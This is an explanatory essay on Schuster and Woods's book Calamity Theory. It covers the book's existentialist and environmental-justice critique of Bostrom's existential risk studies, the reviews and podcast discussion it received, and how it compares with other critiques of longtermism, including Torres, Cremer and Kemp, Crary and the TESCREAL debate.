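# The reception of Calamity Theory and its place among critiques of longtermism

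## What does Calamity Theory argue?

*Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* is a short book in which two literary scholars, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, criticise the academic study of human extinction, above all as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom shaped it. The University of Minnesota Press published it on 19 October 2021, when Schuster taught English at Western University in Ontario and Woods taught English at the University of British Columbia. Both work in the environmental humanities, the study of environmental questions through literature, history, philosophy and culture. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Schuster recalled that he came across Bostrom while trying to read everything he could on animal and human extinction. He found Bostrom's account of the subject "remarkably developed"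 and very far from his own.

*Calamity Theory* is 136 pages in paperback and free to read online under a Creative Commons licence. It belongs to the series Forerunners: Ideas First, which the publisher describes as work "between fresh ideas and finished books". The publisher also calls the book the first to examine the rise of existential risk thinking.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the field its central definition of an existential risk, as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones. Because the definition includes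 curtailed potential, an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, the "crunch", covers a future in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity".

Existential risk studies is a research field that has developed since the early 2000s. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the chief one. Much of its support comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. In the book's third chapter, Schuster and Woods name existential risk and transhumanism as their targets. They don't use the word longtermism there, but longtermists rely on much the same reasoning about the size of the future.

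### The arithmetic of the far future

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers to that reasoning. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. These assumptions come close to total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. He then supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. At roughly a century per life, that gives

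10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Suppose someone now lowers the risk of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred times the value of saving a million people. This is Bostrom's cautious estimate. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, his lower bound rises to the equivalent of 10⁵² ordinary lives.

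From this he draws a rule, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb and says there are other moral ends. Still, he writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

### Whose extinction counts

The book has three main chapters, "Endgame Philosophy", "Probability and Speculation" and "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk". Schuster later summed up its targets as "utilitarian maximization, probabilistic scenario planning, and transhumanist advocacy" in an essay for *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, from CAPAS, a Heidelberg research centre on apocalypse. He does not assign these targets to chapters, but their order roughly fits the chapter titles.

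Calamity Theory's objection to utilitarian maximisation starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because defining the worst possible loss also means deciding what is worth keeping. His definition does not mention humans, animals or anything ecological. It places value on "Earth-originating intelligent life", which, as Schuster points out in the CAPAS essay, could one day mean an artificial intelligence.

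Bostrom intended this breadth. In the 2013 paper he argues that there is no reason to think the biological species marks the boundary of what we should value. He says that if people changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Permanently losing the possibility of such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

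Schuster told The Good Robot that Bostrom's scheme depends heavily on intelligence but describes it only in a thin, rationalistic way. He said that emotional, artistic and social intelligence matter just as much to the human condition, and that caring for the planet might also be a form of superintelligence. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods take a harsher version of this criticism from the critical theorist Claire Colebrook. She reads Bostrom as wanting to preserve intelligence and valuing the human species as its carrier. When intelligence is the measure, she argues, some lives count as better than others, and she sees "the logic of extinction" in that ranking. Schuster and Woods add that people who thought themselves more intelligent have long committed violence against those they thought less intelligent.

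The ranking of genocides follows from the same scheme. Bostrom's 2002 chart lists genocide as a local terminal risk, and he notes that several "Indian nations" met that end. It is terminal for the people concerned but not existential, because humanity as a whole survives. He writes that even the worst past wars, epidemics and natural disasters are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". On the 2013 paper's graph of world population, the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

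Bostrom says that an endurable risk can be extremely serious and that these events were tragic for the people they struck, but his claim concerns humanity's long-run fate. Schuster objects to the method that produces such a claim. In the CAPAS essay, he calls its analyses "unnecessarily callous" towards historical mass violence and says that this way of thinking offers too little care to people whose lives and ways of life are now threatened by racist and colonialist policies or by economies that exploit them.

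Calamity Theory also argues that existential risk research neglects animals. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes threats to biodiversity as global but endurable risks. Schuster and Woods respond by quoting the Indigenous writer Winona LaDuke, who argues, in Schuster's summary on the podcast, that no animal extinction happens without some oppression of people alongside it. Schuster found it remarkable that researchers who study extinction so rarely mention the extinctions already under way.

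### The unlikely, the impossible and the inevitable

The second critique concerns how the field reasons about events that have never happened. Schuster and Woods write that "rational" in this case means "quantification and mathematical calculation", including the probability theory that insurers use for risk analysis. Insurers have records of past losses, but nobody has a record of human extinctions. Bostrom concedes much of this. He wrote in 2013 that most of the risk this century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities, but he denied that this makes the risk negligible.

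In their third chapter, Schuster and Woods say that the field has never properly theorised the difference between the unlikely and the impossible, and they treat this as one of its fundamental features. Bostrom's 2002 paper illustrates the problem. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not rule the disaster out. He judges the risk by the best estimate available at the time. An impossible event can therefore be listed alongside improbable ones until someone proves it impossible, and until then the calculation multiplies its small estimated probability by an astronomical loss.

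Schuster and Woods make fun of Bostrom's best-known scenario, in which an AI told to make paper clips converts the whole Earth, including people, into raw material. They ask who would program a machine to make endless paper clips, and they call the idea "a capitalist fever dream".

Calamity Theory also criticizes what it calls a "future anterior logic" in the work of Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher of existential risk. The term comes from the grammatical tense of "will have been" and describes judging the present from an imagined end. The third chapter explores the same habit in Ray Brassier, a philosopher from outside the field. Brassier argues that because the sun will die and matter itself will eventually disintegrate, extinction has in a sense already cancelled whatever meaning people find in their lives.

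Brassier thinks extinction is inevitable, while Bostrom and Ord think people should strive to avoid it. Schuster and Woods use Brassier's view against Bostrom and Ord. They argue that even transhuman minds would have to face the end of the universe, so theorists who hope to prevent every extinction must either ignore that end or choose an earlier cut-off without saying so. Schuster and Woods do not side with Brassier either, because they think cosmology is too uncertain to settle questions of meaning, and they cite physicists who defend cyclic models of the universe.

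*Calamity Theory* concludes that risk management and utilitarianism, when stretched to cosmic scales, become "absurd ways of denying the inevitability of extinction". It tentatively prefers a medium-length time horizon for political thought, such as the hundred thousand years in *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about burying nuclear waste. It also argues that people should be able to use calculation in assessing existential risks and still criticise the reliance on statistical models.

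### Existential risk without existentialism

At the start of the third chapter, Schuster and Woods say that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss, in an interview or an essay, what the word "existential" means. Bostrom and his colleagues use it for a threat to all of human existence, but it is also the name of a philosophical tradition whose thinkers wrote a good deal about mortality. Because the field is openly interdisciplinary, Schuster and Woods do not accept the old quarrel between analytic and continental philosophy as an excuse for ignoring that tradition.

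Calamity Theory describes existential philosophy as starting from lived, bodily existence rather than from God, nature or abstract reason. On this view, an outside observer can learn much about a person but can never fully replace that person's own view. Nothing guarantees that a life will have meaning. People have to make that meaning themselves, while finite and vulnerable, and in that sense existence is "inherently 'risky'".

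These philosophers thought about extinction early on. Kierkegaard opened *Fear and Trembling* (1843) with an image of human generations passing away like leaves in a forest, and in 1873 Nietzsche imagined a star cooling and its "clever beasts" dying. *Calamity Theory* takes from Heidegger the idea that care, for oneself and for a world shared with others, is part of the basic structure of human existence. It does so with reservations, noting his fascism and anti-Semitism and remarking that the human being in his philosophy has no race, sex or parents, and never eats. Its preferred starting points are Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about what it is like to live as a woman or as a Black person.

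Schuster and Woods then return to Bostrom. If finitude and uncertainty make an existence what it is, they argue, a programme to engineer them away would "de-existentialize the human" rather than simply protect human beings. They point to Bostrom's goal of "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation can produce nearly as much, and control nature nearly as fully, as is possible. In his 2013 classification, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it survives but never reaches this point. Schuster and Woods conclude that, for Bostrom, "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential".

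Calamity Theory also disputes transhumanism's claim to stand for freedom. Transhumanists want enhancement to be "widely available" and a matter of individual choice. Schuster and Woods reply that wide availability is far from consensual, free and universal access, and that no new technology in history has reached everyone equally. They note that Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Bostrom's circle, informally polled transhumanists and found many "clearly existentialist in outlook" who had joined the movement in search of meaning. Schuster and Woods find this self-defeating, because such people would use the existential condition to escape from it.

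Calamity Theory sees a related difficulty with superintelligence, meaning a machine intellect far beyond the human. It credits Bostrom with "astute analyses" of how hard it would be to give such a machine human ethics, but argues that humans do not agree on values among themselves and have hardly begun to align their values with those of other animals. Woods added on The Good Robot that superintelligence seems to be both the worst danger and the goal.

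The chapter gives the most space to an objection from Brassier, this time arguing from the left. He asks why anyone should accept birth, suffering and death as fixed. He argues that humans already depend on tools, machines and microbes, so there is no sacred natural balance to disturb, and that a just society might use technology to remake the human condition for everyone's benefit. Schuster and Woods agree that no such balance exists, but reply that this does not mean everything should be open to redesign, least of all to suit human interests. They add that some redesigns could be irreversible, because a technology that escaped collective control could take away people's present ability to revise their condition.

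*Calamity Theory* takes its ethical principle from Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that modern technology had given people the power to destroy the conditions of ethics, and with it a new duty to preserve the human ability to have obligations at all. He found no matching duty to reach perfection or to end all suffering. "Only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible," he wrote. Schuster and Woods read him as ruling out permanent decisions about the human condition on behalf of later generations, and they extend the rule to other animals. They think his demand that a habitable world should exist "through all future time" goes too far.

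### Consent, participation and environmental justice

Calamity Theory develops its own proposals in response to two remedies that Schuster and Woods dislike. The first is pervasive surveillance, perhaps under a benevolent authoritarian government, which they say Bostrom and others have suggested as a defence against people who might destroy the world. Schuster and Woods doubt that it would stop every such person and expect it to create new existential risks. The second is "moral bioenhancement", the proposal by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu to make people, and men in particular, behave better by biological means. Both remedies apply a technical fix from above, whereas Schuster and Woods want informed agreement among the people concerned.

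In place of these, Calamity Theory calls for new forms of democracy, with collective decisions, consent and hospitality on a planetary scale. It suggests that the only way to truly mitigate existential risks may be to persuade everyone to share the planet, with its burdens as well as its benefits. It acknowledges that the institutions for this do not exist, and that people still have to invent what "may be a kind of planetary government". Existential thought alone will not stop a catastrophe, it concedes, but it argues that practices of care, together with useful technology, have made recent catastrophes survivable, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

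Schuster's CAPAS essay gives the same programme in plainer terms. He agrees with Bostrom that existential risks need urgent study and should be of paramount importance to decision-makers. He disagrees about the methods, which he wants to base on environmental justice, meaning reciprocity, consent, collaboration and a fair sharing of the burdens of living on one planet. His proposals include renewable energy, more bikes, fresh water for everyone and enough time for people to take part in decisions without being exhausted. He says none of this needs superintelligence or human enhancement. The book is slightly more open to superintelligence. Its third chapter allows that people might welcome living with "some kinds of superintelligence" if these widened the conditions for care.

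## What did reviewers and humanities scholars make of the book?

At least two academic publications reviewed *Calamity Theory*, one in literary studies and one in social epistemology, the study of how people produce and share knowledge together. Two feminist scholars of technology also discussed it at length with Schuster and Woods. Most of the commentary was friendly, but one review raised a real difficulty about how closely existentialism and existential risk are related.

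### Harms already under way

Mark Bould (2023), a professor of film and literature at the University of the West of England, reviewed the book for *American Literary History* in a four-page piece titled *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory*. The journal accepted the review in June 2022, eight months after the book came out, and published it in May 2023.

Bould starts with damage that people are doing now, rather than with Bostrom, superintelligence or the far future. His first paragraph lists rising carbon dioxide and temperatures, depleted soil and water, acidifying oceans, and the "environmental pressure cookers that brew novel viruses". He adds that spending on borders and armed forces far exceeds spending on climate change, and that much of this border and military spending makes climate change worse by burning fossil fuels and extending "fossil capitalism". The list ends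 with the sixth extinction, the current mass loss of species.

Schuster had the same priorities when he complained that extinction researchers rarely mention the extinctions going on around them. Bould's emphasis on capitalism also matches Schuster's comments on the podcast The Good Robot. Schuster found existential risk researchers radical when imagining utopias but unwilling to make "basic criticisms of things like capitalism". He thought capitalism adds to existential risk by leaving everyone economically insecure. Eleanor Drage, one of the podcast's two hosts, agreed that the slow violence of capitalism is "not as sexy" as a sudden catastrophe.

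Bostrom could accept every item on Bould's list without changing his mind, because he counts a harm as existential only if it causes a permanent loss to humanity's future. To persuade him, a critic would have to show either that these harms could add up to such a loss or that permanence is the wrong test. Schuster tried the first argument on the podcast when he said that the disappearance of animals increases other threats to human existence. The book makes the second argument when it attacks Bostrom's definition.

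Booksellers advertise Schuster and Woods's book by quoting the "ALH Online Review", which calls it "a slender but essential volume". The unnamed reviewer describes existential risk studies as "deeply problematic" and increasingly influential, and credits Schuster and Woods with "a thorough grasp of statistical modelling and continental philosophy". ALH usually stands for *American Literary History*, so the reviewer may be Bould.

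The third chapter's long engagement with existential philosophy supports the second half of that compliment, but the first half, about statistical modelling, is more doubtful. On probability, the chapter raises the conceptual question of whether the field can tell the unlikely from the impossible. That question is fair and needs no statistics, but the chapter doesn't rebuild anyone's model or dispute a particular estimate. Woods also said on the podcast that some people give AI a one in six chance of driving humans extinct within the century. The well-known one-in-six figure comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and covers all existential risks together. Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten. A slip in conversation is weak evidence about the book, but the praise for statistical modelling still looks generous.

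### A coincidence of wording?

The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online companion to the journal *Social Epistemology*, published a review that engages directly with the book's third critique. The review calls the use of existentialism against Bostrom "fruitful", but says the most interesting thing about the book is "the irony at its heart". It describes the word shared by existentialism and existential risk as a "coincidence of word choice". The irony seems to be that a good line of attack on Bostrom comes from a tradition that has almost nothing in common with his project except that word.

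The reviewer was probably Adam Riggio. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's *Site Bibliography* lists an eleven-page piece of his from 2022, "The Weak-Willed Heart of Transhumanism's Dreaming". The attribution is an inference from the piece's subject and date, since its title does not name the book. Riggio has written more than thirty pieces for the site since 2012. In the title of one from 2015, he asked what the point of biotechnological enhancement is "If You'll Still Be the Same Old Jerk".

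The remark about coincidence poses some difficulty for Schuster and Woods. Their chapter title, "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk", implies that the concept descends from existentialism, and their main evidence that the field has neglected these roots is its silence about what "existential" means. But if Bostrom simply needed an adjective for threats to humanity's existence and chose the ordinary one, that silence would be expected and would not show that the field had forgotten its origins. The chapter does offer one actual link, Anders Sandberg's poll of transhumanists, but the poll is some evidence of why people joined the movement, not that existentialism shaped the concept of existential risk.

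The objection does not undermine the chapter's central argument, which is against engineering away human finitude. The argument's merits would be the same if Bostrom had called his subject "extinction risk". But Schuster and Woods can no longer suggest that the field has neglected its own existentialist heritage. They have to show that existentialists can teach something to people whose work does not derive from existentialism, and most of the chapter tries to do so.

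### Bodies, empires and volcanoes

Drage and her co-host, Kerry Mackereth, largely agreed with the book, and their questions applied its argument to their own field. Mackereth connected it with the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, who argues against treating intelligence as separable from a body. She also pointed to an irony in the book, that an upgraded humanity would depend on mining, energy and infrastructure that benefit a few people, while climate change harms the poorest most.

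Woods accepted the connection and said that feminist work on embodiment was "basically completely absent" from discussions of existential risk. He explained his position using a distinction between transhumanism and posthumanism that he had learned from his doctoral supervisor, Cary Wolfe. Transhumanism, on this account, is an extreme humanism that tries to multiply one human trait, usually rationality. Posthumanists in Wolfe's sense doubt that there is a separate human being at all, because people exist only through their relations with other species and with technology. Woods called the hope of freeing intelligence from the body "a deeply Christian dream", a version of the immortal soul.

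Mackereth put Bostrom's view more strongly than he did. In her summary, people must leave their mortal bodies and merge with technology or fail to achieve their potential. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that it might be a disaster if humanity permanently lost the possibility of such a change. On that view, a contented, unenhanced humanity could still be a disaster, which Schuster found "really astonishing", but no particular person has to give up their body.

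Mackereth said that most of the field's key thinkers had not dealt with race and empire "in any meaningful sense". She gave the example of famines under the British Empire, which people still don't treat as existential risks to the groups that suffered them. Drawing on her research into anti-Asian racism and AI, she added that discussions of AI tend to present China as the threat and white men in Silicon Valley as the people in danger. Her point about AI extends the book's question of whose extinction counts to include whom people see as the cause.

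Woods answered with an argument from the Indigenous environmental scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that settlers have begun to worry about apocalypse when Indigenous peoples have been living through the end of their worlds for centuries. The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about the word "existential". His chart already lists genocide as terminal for its victims, but Mackereth and Woods want to call it existential too, because harms described that way get priority. Researchers who did this would need another term for a loss from which no part of humanity could recover, and they would still have to decide how to weigh such a loss against genocide.

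Drage traced the names of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) to T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, though only "bang" and "whimper" appear in it. The poem is about lost souls who come to recognise their condition with some humility, and she asked what Bostrom had missed by borrowing its language while ignoring human hatred and division. Schuster, her guest, was milder. He found the terms "jargon heavy" and wondered how useful they were, but he gave Bostrom credit for imagination and thought that inventing utopias and dystopias was the right thing to do. He objected that the field "hasn't cornered the market" on either, and named Afrofuturism as a tradition centred on race and community.

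Mackereth's last question was about solidarity. She said the field imagines the future as belonging to an undifferentiated mass of humanity, yet keeps an individual at its centre, often a white man. Schuster replied with the most concrete example in the interview, a lecture he had heard in which a well-known existential risk scholar argued that researchers should study how to make volcanoes erupt on command, because eruptions cool the atmosphere. Schuster said that most of these volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that the lecturer did not mention asking them. The example makes the book's demand for consent easier to assess. A planned eruption might lower the risk to the world as a whole while endangering a few communities, and a calculation of total expected benefit contains no step at which those communities can refuse.

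### Who read it, and as what

The two known reviews had different audiences. Bould, who works on literature and film, was writing for readers of American literary scholarship, many of whom would have had little reason to follow Bostrom. The other review appeared on the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, a site where philosophers and social scientists argue about knowledge. The site had been publishing arguments about transhumanism for years, including Bostrom's own "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" in 2017, so its regular readers could compare the book's portrait of him with something he had written.

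In apocalypse studies, CAPAS also published an essay by Schuster restating the book's argument, but that doesn't show what other scholars in the field thought of it. The Directory of Open Access Books lists *Calamity Theory* under the history of Western philosophy and under philosophical traditions and schools of thought, although Schuster and Woods teach English. Those headings show how cataloguers classified the book's topic, but not who read it.

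Woods himself limited the scope of the book's criticism. He told The Good Robot that existential risk is a fast-changing field and that the book concentrates on its early philosophical model. Many people who now work under the same name, he said, analyse future threats and human suffering in ways relevant to policy and make little use of that model. He defended the book's focus by saying that magazines, newspapers and popular online lectures still present the early model, and that it pays almost no attention to race or colonialism. The defence is reasonable as far as public influence goes, but the book's argument largely does not cover the newer policy work.

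## How does the book compare with other critiques of longtermism?

Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory* came out in 2021, the same year as several of the better-known critiques of longtermism. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had once written a book defending longtermism, self-published a critique of it that year, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* Haydn Belfield called it a "minibook" in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (Torres published as Phil at the time). Torres also published *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs on 28 July and *Against longtermism* in the magazine Aeon on 19 October, the same day *Calamity Theory* appeared. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* followed in December and was republished as a book chapter in 2024.

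Later critics had material that Schuster and Woods could not have used. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, published the bestseller *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major funder of longtermist causes, filed for bankruptcy.

Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk*, a history of how people came to see that their species could die out, was published in 2020, before *Calamity Theory*, which its publisher describes as the first book to examine the rise of existential risk thinking. Yannick Fritz (2023) summarises *X-Risk* in *Philosophy Against the Present*. In Moynihan's account, European thinkers long assumed that the world was good in itself, until Kant made human beings the source of values. Astronomers gave up the idea that other planets were full of rational life, and Darwin made extinction an ordinary part of evolution.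 In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Moynihan says he had found hundreds of books on the history of apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction.

Moynihan worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote sympathetically about its concerns. Torres's minibook was hostile and dealt with the current movement, but it had no publisher. The claim should therefore be narrower. Schuster and Woods seem to have written the first critical book on the modern field to come from an academic press. They are more modest themselves, mentioning "a few important analyses" by earlier critical theorists in their third chapter and discussing Claire Colebrook's at some length.

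### Buttons and ripples

Torres has no quarrel with caring about future generations. The target is the idea that intelligent life must above all fulfil its "potential", which Torres takes to mean subjugating nature, replacing humanity with a posthuman species, colonising space and filling computers with simulated people. A potential that large swamps everything else. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who, by Bostrom's calculation, could live in our supercluster of galaxies. That percentage is 10⁻¹³, so the second option helps

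10²³ × 10⁻¹³ = 10¹⁰ people,

ten times as many. Torres applies the same test to MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves. They had written that if 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives saved. Torres puts them in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes the future population very slightly more likely, and says they would have to toss a coin.

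The minibook's title comes from Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters in history are "mere ripples". Torres argues that longtermists who reason this way trivialise past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimise future ones. Schuster also accused them of trivialising past atrocities, and the philosopher Alice Crary applies this charge to present harms. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) objects to asking whether global heating will cause extinction or "only" kill billions. She points out that heating is already killing people and that the harm falls mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups whom earlier injustices left exposed.

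Bostrom's words support the complaint about the past, whatever he meant by the comparison. The prediction about future conduct has weaker support. Torres says that in one of Bostrom's examples the right act is "obviously" to sacrifice billions of people, but Bostrom offered his maxim only as a rule of thumb. Torres also quotes the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Crary reports that Beckstead has since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. She adds that he has not withdrawn the reasoning.

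Torres makes a stronger case about where longtermists direct attention. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has given large sums to the field, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". His reasoning follows directly from the definition of existential risk, and quoting him is enough to support Torres's point.

### Reform or rejection

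Cremer and Kemp wrote from inside the field, as both had ties to its research centres. Fritz quotes a remark that they still considered themselves longtermists, "probs just not the techno utopian kind". They describe academic attention to human extinction as "commendable and overdue". They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which bases existential risk research on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

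Cremer and Kemp object that a few people's values decide what counts as a catastrophe for everyone. Bostrom's test is whether humanity reaches technological maturity, so a nuclear war that kills everybody falls into the same category as a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this odd. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 members who responded were male.

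Those figures cover only people who joined one association, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people in general would accept transhumanist premises. They also grant that an unpopular theory may be true. Their case is that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is dangerous to let one minority view, backed by wealthy donors, steer policy for the whole species. They warn of "response risk", the danger that researchers might recommend responses that do more harm than good. They would separate the study of what could kill people from the ethics of whether extinction or stagnation is bad, borrow methods from climate science and disaster planning, and involve the public in the judgements through surveys and deliberation.

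Crary thinks the problem is too fundamental for this sort of repair. After FTX collapsed, journalists accused longtermists of flattering rich donors, a criticism she calls correct but "desperately incomplete". Her own criticism starts with how longtermists compare lives. They assume that someone can measure well-being from what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", and so add up lives across countries and centuries. Crary argues that nobody can recognise injustice from that point of view. In her view, an arrangement is unjust because of its history and the social relations that sustain it, and a detached observer sets these aside.

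Crary applies the same argument to longtermists' calculations. Many people feel that adding another happy person to the world is, in itself, neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. Longtermists reject it, so trillions of unborn people dominate their sum. Crary doesn't defend neutrality. She says the question has no coherent answer in the abstract, so philosophers should dissolve it rather than solve it, and then the sum "simply falls apart". Her argument also rules out a proposal made in 2021 by Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired effective altruism. Singer would drop the emphasis on extinction and return to reducing poverty, which does good whether or not this century is a turning point. Crary replies that effective altruists compare lives by the same detached method as longtermists.

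It is the most ambitious of these arguments and the easiest to resist. Some effective altruists reply that nothing in principle stops them from assessing movements for justice or using sociologists' qualitative measures. Crary answers that they would still be aggregating from no particular standpoint. But she does not say at what point comparison becomes illegitimate, which matters to anyone who thinks it better to save two drowning people than one. Her criticism of how longtermists treat climate change doesn't depend on where that point lies. Toby Ord argues that environmental damage would more likely lead to extinction indirectly, through political instability, and Crary reasonably asks why that should make it less urgent.

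Schuster and Woods fall between these positions. Like Cremer and Kemp, they want people to keep studying existential risks, using calculation where it helps, and to make decisions about them democratically. The two pairs differ over what a democracy may decide. If a well-informed majority voted for an irreversible redesign of human beings, Cremer and Kemp's procedures would offer no obvious reason to refuse. Schuster and Woods could object, following Hans Jonas, that the vote would bind every later generation.

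### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres later joined the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in attacking a much broader group of ideologies. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics for that site. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning.

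Gebru and Torres set out the TESCREAL thesis in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence at all and trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They urge researchers to instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

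Some of the history is well documented. Fritz notes that the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957, called the search for a eugenic policy "not only an urgent but an inspiring task". Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, meaning the possibility that people with lower IQs will have more children than the intellectually talented. Transhumanists usually answer that their version of enhancement rests on liberal principles. The shared history is better evidence of where the ideas came from than of why a particular engineer works on AI today.

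The main objection to the acronym TESCREAL is that it groups together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that these people share premises. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about policy but both accept liberal democracy. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

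According to Globaia's summary, Gebru and Torres defend their grouping by saying that their claim is about the ideologies that drive the race. They accept that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes every part of them, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. Cremer and Kemp had defended their own grouping in a similar way. They called the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type" and argued that economists can speak of capitalism even though every capitalist country is different. Both defences justify using a label to describe a climate of opinion, but they don't justify inferring from it what any one person believes or will do, which is what Brennan objects to.

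Brennan also thinks the disagreement over climate change is mostly factual. Ord gives climate change a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who took that figure seriously and cared about the far future would want far more climate action than governments now take, perhaps even a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. Brennan is right that this ranking depends on factual estimates, but the decision to rank dangers by their chance of ending humanity, rather than by the deaths and suffering they cause, is a moral one, which Torres and Crary dispute.

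The objection about merging applies less to *Calamity Theory*. When Schuster and Woods criticise Bostrom, they mostly quote Bostrom himself, and they keep Ray Brassier's left-wing case for remaking humanity separate from his. They sometimes generalise from Bostrom to "the field", as if everyone in it wanted a transhuman future. This is partly justified for Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it is now" might squander our legacy. But little in the third chapter would apply to a researcher who studies pandemics and hopes only for human survival. Woods more or less conceded this when he limited the book's target to the early philosophical model.

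### What Schuster and Woods add

| Critique | Target | Grounds | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and Woods | Bostrom's texts and the early field | Existential philosophy, ecology | Close reading | Care, consent, planetary democracy |
| Torres's 2021 essays | Longtermism as a movement | Harm to people now alive | Longtermists' papers, donors' remarks, personal experience | Slower technological development, or none |
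| Cremer and Kemp | A research approach | Moral uncertainty, poor methods | Definitions, surveys | A more varied field, public deliberation |
| Crary | An ideology and its institutions | Failure to see injustice | MacAskill's and Ord's books, grants | Movements for social justice |
| Gebru and Torres | Ideologies behind the AI race | Descent from eugenics | Intellectual history | AI for defined, testable tasks |

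None of the other critiques builds its case on existentialism. Crary comes closest because she also denies that a detached observer can see everything that matters, but she is concerned with what the observer misses in society, while Schuster and Woods are concerned with how a mortal person sees their own life. Fritz borrows a related idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that a utilitarian agent becomes a mere "channel" for other people's projects and becomes alienated from their own.

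Torres and Crary mainly object to what longtermists would sacrifice to reach utopia, whereas Schuster and Woods, who take an existentialist approach, also object to utopia itself. They ask whether chess is still a game if a program always wins. They think a superintelligence that solved every problem might likewise leave people safe but with nothing at stake. This argument would hold even if every calculation of expected value were correct and nobody suffered along the way. It will not persuade people who would gladly give up some precariousness in exchange for not dying, and Schuster and Woods would also need to explain why a much longer but still finite life would lack what a short one has.

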